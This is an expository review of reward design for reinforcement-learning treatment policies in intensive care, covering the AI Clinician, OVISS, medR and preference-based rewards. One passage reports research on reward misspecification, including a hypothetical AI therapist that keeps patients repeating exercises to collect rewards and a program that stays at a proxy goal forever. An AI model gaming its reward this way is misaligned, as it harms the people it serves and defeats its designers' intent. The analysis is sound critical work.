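In their 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defended using survival as the only reward. They cited evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can worsen survival, as suppressing extra heartbeats did in CAST. They added that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". The septic shock case describes a policy that rewards such numbers alongside survival.

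The protection is incomplete because any survival reward needs a cutoff. With a 90-day cutoff, a patient who dies on day 91 counts as a success. If the data cover only deaths in hospital, so does a patient who goes home to die.

### What the reward leaves out

Patients in the Boston data had an average of about 14 treatment decisions each, but only one outcome, survival or death. If one change of dose cut the death rate from 20% to 19%, even a randomized trial would need about 25,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI Clinician had to compare up to 25 treatments in each of 750 states, or up to 18,750 combinations, more than the number of admissions it learned from.

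The reward also treats every survivor alike. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients survive on treatment X, but 40 of them need permanent nursing care. On treatment Y, 78 survive and only 8 need such care. A policy rewarded for survival chooses X. If life with permanent nursing care is worth $q$ on a scale where independent life is 1 and death is 0, the totals are

$$X=40+40q,\qquad Y=70+8q.$$

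X is better only for patients whose $q$ is above 0.94. A later case describes researchers who score recovery from discharge notes.

Some patients in intensive care have chosen to limit their treatment, and their deaths can distort what the algorithm learns. Suppose that 100 patients with low blood pressure receive no vasopressors. Twenty of them have chosen comfort care, and all 20 die. Of the other 80, 16 die (20%), so the death rate without vasopressors is 36%. If 25% of similar patients on vasopressors die, the drugs will appear to save lives, although patients who wanted full treatment did better without them. The reward also counts all 20 deaths under comfort care as failures, even if those patients received the care they wanted.

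Komorowski and colleagues knew of this problem and excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. They counted treatment as withdrawn if a patient had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours. That rule misses anyone who declined vasopressors from the start. In the example, including these patients shifts the policy toward vasopressors. The AI Clinician also recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, though there are other possible reasons for that.

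### The critique and the reply

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter and colleagues, 2019) challenged the AI Clinician's policy and its evaluation. One of the paper's most serious objections was that, in most runs, the evaluation method scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors higher than the doctors' treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the method evaluates a no-drug policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their reply explains the odd result, but it is also a concession that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. Recommending more vasopressor rules out the crudest form of this bias, but it does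 not show that the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's advice were as sick as the rest.

Other parts of the reply are also weaker than they first appear:

- **Rare treatments.** In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.
- **Accuracy of the model.** Simulated patients died at a rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% of real ones. But the simulation followed the doctors' policy, so the match says little about what would happen under a different one.
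- **Matching doses.** The finding that mortality was lowest when doses matched used each patient's average. The authors acknowledged that a patient who received a liter too much fluid and later a liter too little would count as a perfect match.

The AI Clinician's developers had a stronger case against Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the system. That attempt used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so it could not test decisions about whether to start a drug. Jeter and colleagues also worried about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. In their reply, the developers defended earlier use of low doses but accepted that the model might have learned some wrong decisions, and they described the system as nowhere near ready for use on patients.

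### Testing for dangerous doses

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked how often the AI Clinician would make four kinds of decision that experts considered hazardous. Their team included three of the system's developers. The table shows how often doctors had made these decisions when the situation arose.

| Situation | Hazardous decision | Doctors' rate |
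|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in every situation except the third, where the difference could be due to chance. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across the 984,269 data points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original system would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than doctors.

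With a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, survival was no longer the only reward. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so before discounting, avoiding one hazardous decision offsets a 15-percentage-point increase in the risk of death (30/200). The investigators set the penalty by trial and error, at the amount needed to change the policy's behavior, rather than by estimating how much harm each decision does.

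The choice of patients weakens the comparison with doctors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some people at the end of life remained in the data with untreated low blood pressure. Each adds to the doctors' count of hazardous decisions, although the doctors may have been respecting the patient's wishes. End-of-life patients are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because low blood pressure was more often left untreated in patients with less organ failure, and doctors may have judged that those patients could tolerate it.

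The study did not test whether avoiding the four hazards improved survival, but it estimated the original policy's value at 99.5 and the retrained policy's at 90. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which is a reason to distrust the estimate.

### How clinicians used the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians. Each clinician treated four patients on screen, the first without advice. The researchers chose cases in which the system's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

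Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve followed it selectively, for example by accepting the fluids but waiting to see whether a vasopressor was necessary. Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of it. Overall, clinicians chose the recommended combination 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they had not seen it. Explaining the advice made them more confident in the system but no more likely to follow its recommendations.

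The clinicians' objections were mostly practical. Eight expected the system to follow guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. One compared a recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven wanted information the system lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs. The cases contained nothing about what the patients wanted, so the clinicians could not object on those grounds.

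Doctors are right to question advice that differs from their own judgment, but only such advice can improve their decisions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) calls this the "mysterious oracle dilemma": a system may be better on average and still be wrong about a particular patient, and the doctor has no explanation to check. The original evaluation estimated what would happen if doctors followed the policy almost every time, so nobody has evaluated the treatment a patient receives when the doctor follows only some of the advice.

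The AI Clinician's advice had more influence in a larger experiment, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), which asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe exact doses. Seeing the advice changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour, and adding an explanation made little difference (85 mL). The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice.

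### Prospective evidence by late 2026

There is still little evidence from real bedsides. The developers first ran the AI Clinician in "shadow mode", showing batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. Imperial College London then registered a study, *AI Clinician XP2*, to run the system in real time in four London intensive care units, with 64 participants, in preparation for a large randomized trial. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but Imperial has not updated the registration since February of that year, and the study's status is listed as unknown. The plan excluded patients with any limit on their treatment. This avoids the distortion described above, but it also means the study could not show how the system handles patients with goals other than survival.

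*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent experiment, though it used written cases and a different system. Its model finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations had a higher estimated value overall than doctors' decisions. In two kinds of complex case, this advantage was significantly smaller and may have disappeared.

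The investigators then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Without advice, 47.1% of the physicians' choices were treatments that an expert panel had rated as best. With a single recommendation, the share was 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Following every recommendation would have given only 31.8%. When the advice was poor, many physicians moved toward it without adopting it, and these intermediate choices were often good ones. This suggests that a mediocre policy can be harmless, or even useful if it prompts physicians to think again. The panel's ratings were the only measure of success, so the result is not evidence about survival.

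### Rewarding pain relief with and without survival

If a reward based only on survival ignores suffering, one based only on suffering has the opposite problem. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, published in January, compared a pain-only policy with one that also counted deaths. They used records of 47,144 intensive care stays to learn hourly doses of opioids, the sedative propofol and two other kinds of sedative. Over a whole stay, the reward before discounting was

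$$R=-\frac{\text{average pain}}{\text{maximum pain}}-w\times\text{death},$$

where death is 1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. The first policy used $w=0$ and the second $w=10$.

Patients whose actual doses were closer to either policy's recommendations reported less pain. But closeness to the pain-only policy correlated with slightly higher mortality (0.119), while closeness to the joint policy correlated with lower mortality (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For them, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol than doctors had given, while the joint policy recommended fewer opioids and more sustained propofol.

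These correlations don't show that the pain-only policy would kill patients. Its doses resembled those that doctors give to people with many illnesses, who are more likely to die whatever the treatment. The investigators call their results preliminary and haven't yet done an off-policy evaluation. The comparison does show that adding deaths to the reward changed the recommended drugs, especially for the frailest patients.

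The weight of 10 is also a judgment about how much risk pain relief is worth. Before discounting, eliminating the worst possible pain for the whole stay is worth a 10-percentage-point increase in the risk of death, and a three-point reduction on a 10-point pain scale is worth 3 percentage points. However, the method discounts the future by 1% an hour and applies the penalty for death only at the end of the stay, so the risk it accepts for pain relief grows with the length of the stay. Judged from the first dose, complete relief from the worst pain is worth about 15 percentage points of risk over a three-day stay and about 42 over a ten-day stay. Romero-Hernández and Camara selected the weight, along with their networks' technical settings, using measures of how well the networks fitted the data. A patient asked about the same trade-off in a standard gamble might accept far less risk, or more,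 and would have no reason to change the answer because the stay was longer.

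## Vasopressin in septic shock: laboratory and blood-pressure values in the reward

A reward based only on survival, like the AI Clinician's, comes once per patient, no matter how many treatment decisions came before it. Many other systems also reward improvements in blood pressure or laboratory values during treatment. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the report of the OVISS study, describes a prominent example.

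In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that the patient needs vasopressors, and doctors start with norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if norepinephrine is not enough, but do not set a norepinephrine dose at which to add it. Vasopressin tightens blood vessels by a separate route, as *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* explains, so patients who receive it usually need less norepinephrine. The OVISS reward gave points for lowering the norepinephrine dose, and the learned rule started vasopressin in nearly three times as many patients as doctors did. The rule may therefore favor vasopressin partly because giving it raises the reward, whether or not patients benefit.

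### The OVISS rule

The investigators trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Each hour, it decides whether to start vasopressin. A patient's record ends after 120 hours, or earlier if the patient leaves intensive care or has needed no norepinephrine for 12 hours. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a critical care review site, lists the points:

| Event | Points |
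|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to 65 mm Hg over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| Death | −20 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues then compared the rule with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

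| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at that point | 9 | 7 |

When care matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when it did not (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were 0.47 times as high, and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same either way. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour.

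### Points for a lower norepinephrine dose

The SOFA score is awkward as a reward because part of it measures treatment. It adds up scores from 0 to 4 for six organ systems. In the original version, the cardiovascular score is 1 for low blood pressure without vasopressors, 3 for norepinephrine at up to 0.1 µg/kg/min, and 4 for a higher dose, but vasopressin does not count. A doctor who adds vasopressin and cuts norepinephrine from 0.15 to 0.08 therefore lowers the SOFA score by a point, even if the patient's blood pressure and organs are no better. A doctor who raises the norepinephrine dose to rescue a patient can also make the score worse.

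If OVISS used this scoring, such a reduction would earn 3 points for SOFA and 1 for norepinephrine. It could also earn them several times, because each hourly reward looks several hours ahead. Suppose the dose drops six hours after vasopressin starts and stays down. The lower SOFA score then counts in six hourly rewards and the lower dose in four, for a total before discounting of

$$6\times 3+4\times 1=22.$$

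That is more than the 20-point penalty for death. The Bottom Line criticizes this double counting. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *ABC'S of AI* that small repeated rewards can outweigh the penalty for death.

The points for survival have a similar flaw. As The Bottom Line notes, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. A patient who recovers and whose record ends after 30 hours collects 30 survival points. One who is still in shock at 120 hours and later dies in the hospital collects 100, which is 120 minus 20 for the death. Discounting by 1% an hour narrows the gap to 26 points against 64, but the patient who dies still scores higher, which is the opposite of what patients would want.

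The investigators also estimated the rule's advantage over doctors on each part of the reward. It was largest for norepinephrine dose (35) and blood pressure (32), which vasopressin affects most directly, followed by mortality (29), SOFA (28) and lactate (25). These figures do not add up to the overall advantage, which was 31. They only weakly support the suspicion about norepinephrine, because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the rule also did well on mortality. However, one would also expect similar gains on every measure if the patients whose care matched the rule were simply less ill.

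More troubling, the results were no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every part of the reward the same weight. Equal weights make death count for less relative to norepinephrine, so this is what one would expect if the norepinephrine points pull the rule away from saving lives, though the estimate could also just be imprecise. Either way, the finding depends on weights that, according to The Bottom Line, seem arbitrary and do not come from patients' preferences.

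Murray and colleagues ask for the opposite test, in which the other rewards combined can never exceed the penalty for death. A more direct check would be to retrain the rule without the norepinephrine points or the cardiovascular part of SOFA. If it still started vasopressin in 87% of patients, the suspicion would be wrong.

### What trials of vasopressin have found

Doctors often add vasopressin when norepinephrine is failing, so patients who get it late tend to be sicker. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes findings that survival depended mainly on how sick patients were when they started the drug, rather than on its exact timing. OVISS adjusted for recorded severity, and two checks designed to expose false associations found none. But the records did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. An unrecorded factor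 associated with both matching care and death, each by a ratio of 1.46, could explain the whole result.

The simple rules that OVISS beat were also weak comparisons. One started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, while Murray and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 0.25 would be fairer. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, viewed OVISS more favorably. Achamallah thought it supported starting vasopressin earlier, but did not think it showed that the algorithm was better than clinicians.

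Randomized trials give that idea less support. According to NEJM Clinician, one early trial assigned 778 patients to vasopressin or more norepinephrine to test whether vasopressin reduced the need for norepinephrine. It did, but neither this trial nor later ones showed a clear survival benefit. A pooled analysis cited by Murray and colleagues found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) with vasopressin and similar drugs. *Adjunctive terlipressin versus placebo in the treatment of refractory septic shock* (Xiang and Pan, 2025) summarizes a trial of a related drug that maintained blood pressure better than placebo but did not improve overall mortality. A policy rewarded for blood pressure would have favored that drug.

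In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* reported that starting vasopressin early brought no benefit over starting it later, in a study of 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals. The study was probably VASSPR, a trial that randomized the order in which hospitals used two strategies, although ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* gives an enrollment of 2,050. According to a University of Aberdeen listing, VASSPR's early strategy added vasopressin once the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine.

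The result counts against OVISS even though its rule, unlike a fixed threshold, chooses the moment for each patient. The rule starts vasopressin in 87% of patients, so it differs from usual care mainly by using the drug more widely and earlier. MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients* describes a smaller trial planned at the Cleveland Clinic, which would use alerts in the health record to randomize 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. The OVISS team intends to use its model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, but has not published a trial of it.

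Early vasopressin may also have harms that the reward omits. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min. Among patients whose doctors departed from the protocol, atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, developed in 9 of 19 who received vasopressin early and 5 of 38 who reached that dose but did not receive it. The groups are too small to establish that vasopressin was the cause. But the OVISS reward had no term for atrial fibrillation or for loss of blood flow to the fingers, another known risk, so the rule could not balance either against a lower norepinephrine dose.

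### Rewarding each step

OVISS follows an approach that Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They trained a policy for fluids and vasopressors on records of sepsis patients, with a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death. Every four hours, the policy also received

$$r=-0.025\,I-0.125\,(\text{SOFA}'-\text{SOFA})-2\tanh(\text{lactate}'-\text{lactate}),$$

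where the prime marks the new value and $I$ is 1 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed. The function tanh limits the effect of any one change in lactate to 2 points, so that these rewards would not eclipse survival.

If a patient's SOFA score falls from 10 to 8 and lactate from 4 to 3, the reward is 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77. A one-unit fall in lactate adds about as much reward as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the score's range. The limit also lets a policy gain reward when lactate rises and then returns to its starting level. If lactate rises by 3 in one step, the penalty is 1.99. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next three steps, the reward is 4.57. The policy gains 2.58 points overall, the same as from an 8.6-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival.

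### A means that becomes the goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly a small error of this kind can turn out. Their example has three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0
- an instrumental goal, which is useful only for what it leads to, with a reward of −1
- a terminal goal, which is wanted for itself, with a large reward $M$

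In the first two states, the program can stay or try to move on. A move out of the common state succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A move from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal, after which the program returns to the common state.

Take $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. A program that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others. Its average reward per step is

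$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}=\frac{0.01\times 99}{1.02}=0.97.$$

Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of $M/20=5$ instead of −1 because it leads to the terminal goal. Always moving on now appears to earn 0.01 × 105/1.02 = 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5, so the program stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, the same happens whenever the reward for the instrumental goal is above 0.99, a threshold that is less than 1% of the reward for the terminal goal.

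Their general result concerns a proxy reward $\hat r$ that mixes the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$, which measures what a state leads to:

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,\qquad c>0.$$

If the share $\beta$ stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the program ends up with an average reward of −1 in this example once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The same mixing can occur when a program learns its reward from people's choices, because people choose things partly for their consequences.

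Marklund and colleagues expect this problem when the real goal can't be reached often but a step toward it is easy to repeat. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns a reward each time a patient briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient leaves and brings no more rewards, so the therapist keeps repeating the short exercises. Intensive care is partly similar, since a patient recovers once but can have improved readings in many different hours. OVISS can't repeat a step forever, because its records stop at 120 hours and its rule controls only when vasopressin starts. The danger is that the rule will be biased toward vasopressin.

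### Giving feedback without changing the goal

Designers can avoid this by rewarding progress and taking the same amount back when the patient gets worse. They choose a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that scores how well a patient in state $s$ is doing, and add

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward at each step. Over a stay of $T$ steps, the terms in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

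If $\Phi$ is zero once the stay has ended, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which treatment can't change. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding such a term doesn't change the best policy.

For example, let $\Phi$ be minus the lactate level and $\gamma$ be 1. One patient's lactate goes from 6 to 4, then 5, then 2, giving rewards of +2, −1 and +3. Setting $\Phi$ to zero at the end adds 2, for a total of 6. Another patient's lactate goes from 6 to 7 to 9, giving −1 and −2, and the final step adds 9, so the total is again 6. The program gets immediate feedback, but only the reward for survival can make one policy better than another. The OVISS points do not cancel in this way, because a fall in lactate earns a point and a later rise loses none.

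### The case for rewarding physiology

The value of this guarantee depends on the reward. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that the reward should not be based on survival. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite the best care, so a program that learns from deaths can count treatments as helpful or harmful when they made no difference. They also raise two problems familiar from the AI Clinician: a single outcome is used to judge many decisions, and the reward ignores the condition in which patients survive.

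Xu and colleagues' system, medR, uses a language model to choose important measurements and write a potential from them, which clinicians help check. Older measurements count for less, and each treatment carries a penalty that rises with the dose. The reward contains no term for death, but Xu and colleagues use survival to help select among the candidate rewards, along with measures of how up to date the data are and how efficiently treatment improves the patient's condition.

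medR was tested on records of sepsis, mechanical ventilation and kidney support. In sepsis, the estimated scores were −54.5 for doctors, −45.3 for a policy trained on survival alone, −13.1 for one trained on SOFA and −12.4 for medR. In kidney support, medR was hardly better than the survival policy (−34.7 against −35.0). These scores come from a reward that another language model wrote, not from deaths, so they do not show that medR's patients would live longer. Among sepsis patients who survived, medR agreed with the treatment given 27.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the survival policy (25.4%).

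Xu and colleagues accept that physiological rewards can go wrong. They found signs that simpler ones encouraged policies to keep patients stable without improving their condition, much as in the three-state example. Using a potential prevents a policy from collecting the same points repeatedly. But medR has no separate survival reward, so the cancellation makes its total depend on the patient's first and last recorded condition and the treatments in between. If those readings are a poor guide to what happens to the patient next, the reward will be too.

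Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) make a different compromise in *MedGym*, a set of simulated patients for testing policies. Their sepsis reward combines a smoothed version of SOFA with a penalty for vasopressor use, and they track lactate separately as a safety check. Keeping lactate out of the reward makes it easier to notice when a policy raises its score without helping the patient.

The argument against using mortality as the reward is stronger for ventilators. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, point out that whether a ventilated patient dies depends heavily on the underlying disease, while ventilator settings affect how soon the patient can breathe unaided. Using records of 12,572 patients, they built a reward from ventilator-free days and seven measurements, including blood oxygen and acidity. Each hour, the policy gains up to 1 point for keeping the measurements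 in safe ranges and loses 1 point for time on the ventilator, so good readings alone can't make more time on the ventilator worthwhile.

The values that this policy assigned to treatment correlated with time in the safe ranges (0.37). With a reward of ±100 for survival or death, the correlation disappeared (−0.04), and adding the safe ranges to that reward barely helped (0.04) because survival outweighed them. The balance between rewards therefore matters, although the first correlation is to be expected, since that policy was rewarded for safe ranges. Correlations with the length of ventilation were nearly equal for the two approaches (−0.33 and −0.31), and the study did not test whether either would save more lives.

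Ventilator-free days are closer to what patients care about than lactate is, since time on a ventilator is unpleasant and risky. But defining them still requires a value judgment. Yousuf and colleagues count the days between leaving the ventilator and dying. With a 30-day limit, a patient who comes off the ventilator after 10 days and dies on day 25 scores 15, while one who needs 20 days and survives scores 10. Few patients would prefer the first outcome, and the common alternative of scoring every death as zero would reverse the ranking.

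## Inferring the goal from discharge summaries and past prescriptions

For the septic shock rewards, researchers chose the points for each event themselves. Others have tried to learn the goal from records that doctors had already produced, such as prescriptions and discharge summaries, which describe how a hospital stay went. Neither approach requires questioning patients directly, which helps when patients are too ill to answer. But both work only to the extent that doctors' choices and accounts reflect what patients want.

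### From discharge summary to reward

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, built a reward for fluid and vasopressor doses from the records of 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They used 4-hour steps and 25 dose combinations, as the AI Clinician did. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads each discharge summary and grades the patient's course from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). It also rates, from 0 to 1, how informative the summary is about sepsis treatment.
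2. A program pairs patients who have different grades and counts the higher-graded course as the better one.
3. A neural network learns a reward for each combination of condition and treatment, so that better courses tend to have higher total rewards.
4. Offline reinforcement learning, in this case a form of conservative Q-learning, finds a policy that maximizes the learned reward.

The third stage uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It is the logit formula from the discrete choice experiments, with each patient's total reward over the stay in place of the value of a treatment option. If two patients have totals of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of having the better course. Each pair's weight is the difference in grades multiplied by both informativeness ratings. If the ratings are 0.9 and 0.8, a pair with grades of 5 and 2 has a weight of 3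 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, and a pair with grades of 5 and 4 has a weight of 0.72.

To check the grading, three clinicians on the team graded 150 summaries using the same scale. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), averaged 0.910 between the model and a clinician and 0.917 between two clinicians. The model gave exactly the same grade as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians matched 74% of the time. The investigators also shuffled the grades among patients and learned the reward again. Its correlations with patients' outcomes almost disappeared, so the original grades contained information about how patients fared.

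### Results against other rewards

Tan and colleagues trained more policies with the same algorithm but different rewards. One reward counted only survival. The others combined survival with SOFA and lactate, or with NEWS2, a warning score based mainly on vital signs. The researchers also included a policy that chose doses at random.

For each patient, they measured how far the doctors' doses were from those a policy recommended. They then estimated how outcomes changed with that distance, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity. The table shows the change in outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

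| Outcome | Summaries | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 1.65 | × 1.36 | × 0.99 |
| Days alive without organ support in first week | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +6.5 | −4.2 |
| Fluid per 4-hour step (mL) | +61 | +18 | +17 | +32 | +15 |
| Vasopressor per 4-hour step (µg) | +4.9 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

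Closeness to the summary-based policy was associated with lower mortality about as strongly as closeness to the survival policy was, and more strongly with quick recovery and light treatment. In records of 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, the summary-based policy again had the strongest associations with recovery.

### What the evaluation can establish

In these figures, patients did better when their doctors happened to prescribe doses close to the policy's. Tan and colleagues describe this as an association, and it does not show that following the policy would help.

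Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how misleading this kind of comparison can be. They plotted death rates against distance from a learned sepsis policy and found that death rates were lowest where doctors and the policy agreed. But they got similar curves for a policy of random doses and a policy of never treating anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that usually recommends low doses looks good.

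Tan and colleagues' adjustment for severity reduces this problem, and in the Boston data, distance from the random policy was not associated with mortality. But in the Amsterdam data, patients whose treatment was one standard deviation further from the random policy had 1.27 times the odds of death (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.45). Since random dosing has no medical merit, some bias must have remained after the adjustment.

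The recovery results have a further weakness because the investigators defined recovery partly by treatment. A day without organ support must be free of vasopressors, and shock counts as resolved only after 12 hours without them. A patient who receives a lot of vasopressor therefore does worse on both measures, and their treatment is also far from what any policy that recommends little would give. That distance is linked even more directly to the amount of treatment. A policy of never treating anyone could do very well on these measures, so the summary-based policy's clearest advantages are on the outcomes that are least useful for judging whether it is good.

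Tan and colleagues chose this approach because off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value under one reward, and their policies had different rewards. They could still have estimated every policy's effect on a shared outcome, such as survival, but the estimates might have been very imprecise. When Gottesman and colleagues tried this with their learned policy, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had received the treatment it recommended at every step.

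Confounding can also enter the learned reward. A survival reward depends only on whether the patient lives, but the learned reward also depends on the treatment. If patients on high doses have worse summaries because they were sicker in ways that the 48 recorded variables miss, the network will learn to penalize high doses. The learned reward did penalize them in patients with low SOFA scores. This penalty may be medically sound, but it can't be distinguished from confounding using these data.

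### Who ranked the outcomes

Tan and colleagues wrote the instructions for the language model, and most of the value judgments are in those instructions:

| Grade | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden decline that doctors might have been able to prevent |
| 2 | Death after a prolonged or expected decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting harm, or close to the end of life |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
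| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

Ranking sudden death below prolonged death makes sense in a review of hospital care, where a preventable death is the worst failure. But a patient who is going to die either way might well prefer the sudden death. Under the instructions, a move to hospice or comfort care also "strongly favors Score 3", as does a new and lasting need for dialysis. So a patient who chose hospice and received the care they wanted would probably get the same score as one left dependent on dialysis they had hoped to avoid.

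Training also treats all one-grade differences as equal, so going from a prolonged death to survival on permanent life support counts as much as going from partial to good recovery. Patients who regard permanent life support as no better than death would not value these two changes equally.

The clinicians' agreement with the model can't settle any of this, because they used the same scale. It shows that the model applies the scale about as consistently as they do. The grade also depends on what the doctor recorded in the summary, so it can't reflect a patient's dread of going back on a ventilator if nobody wrote it down. Former intensive care patients could compare pairs of courses themselves, and the rest of the method would work unchanged.

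### Working backwards from prescriptions

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from people's decisions and infers the goal that would explain them. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, adapted it to a single choice between two treatments with two outcomes, $Y$ and $Z$. They assume that doctors try to maximize each patient's utility but sometimes fail. The utility is a weighted sum like the one in the schizophrenia case, with weight $\omega$ on $Y$ and $1-\omega$ on $Z$. The probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives the best treatment is

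$$P(\text{best treatment}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x^{\top}\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ describes which patients doctors are more likely to treat well.

To estimate the weight $\omega$, researchers first use regression to predict both outcomes under each treatment. They then try many values of $\omega$ between 0 and 1. For each value, they find the best treatment for every patient and compare it with what the doctor prescribed. They keep the $\omega$ and $\beta$ that make the actual prescriptions most probable. In an extended version, $\omega$ can vary with patients' characteristics.

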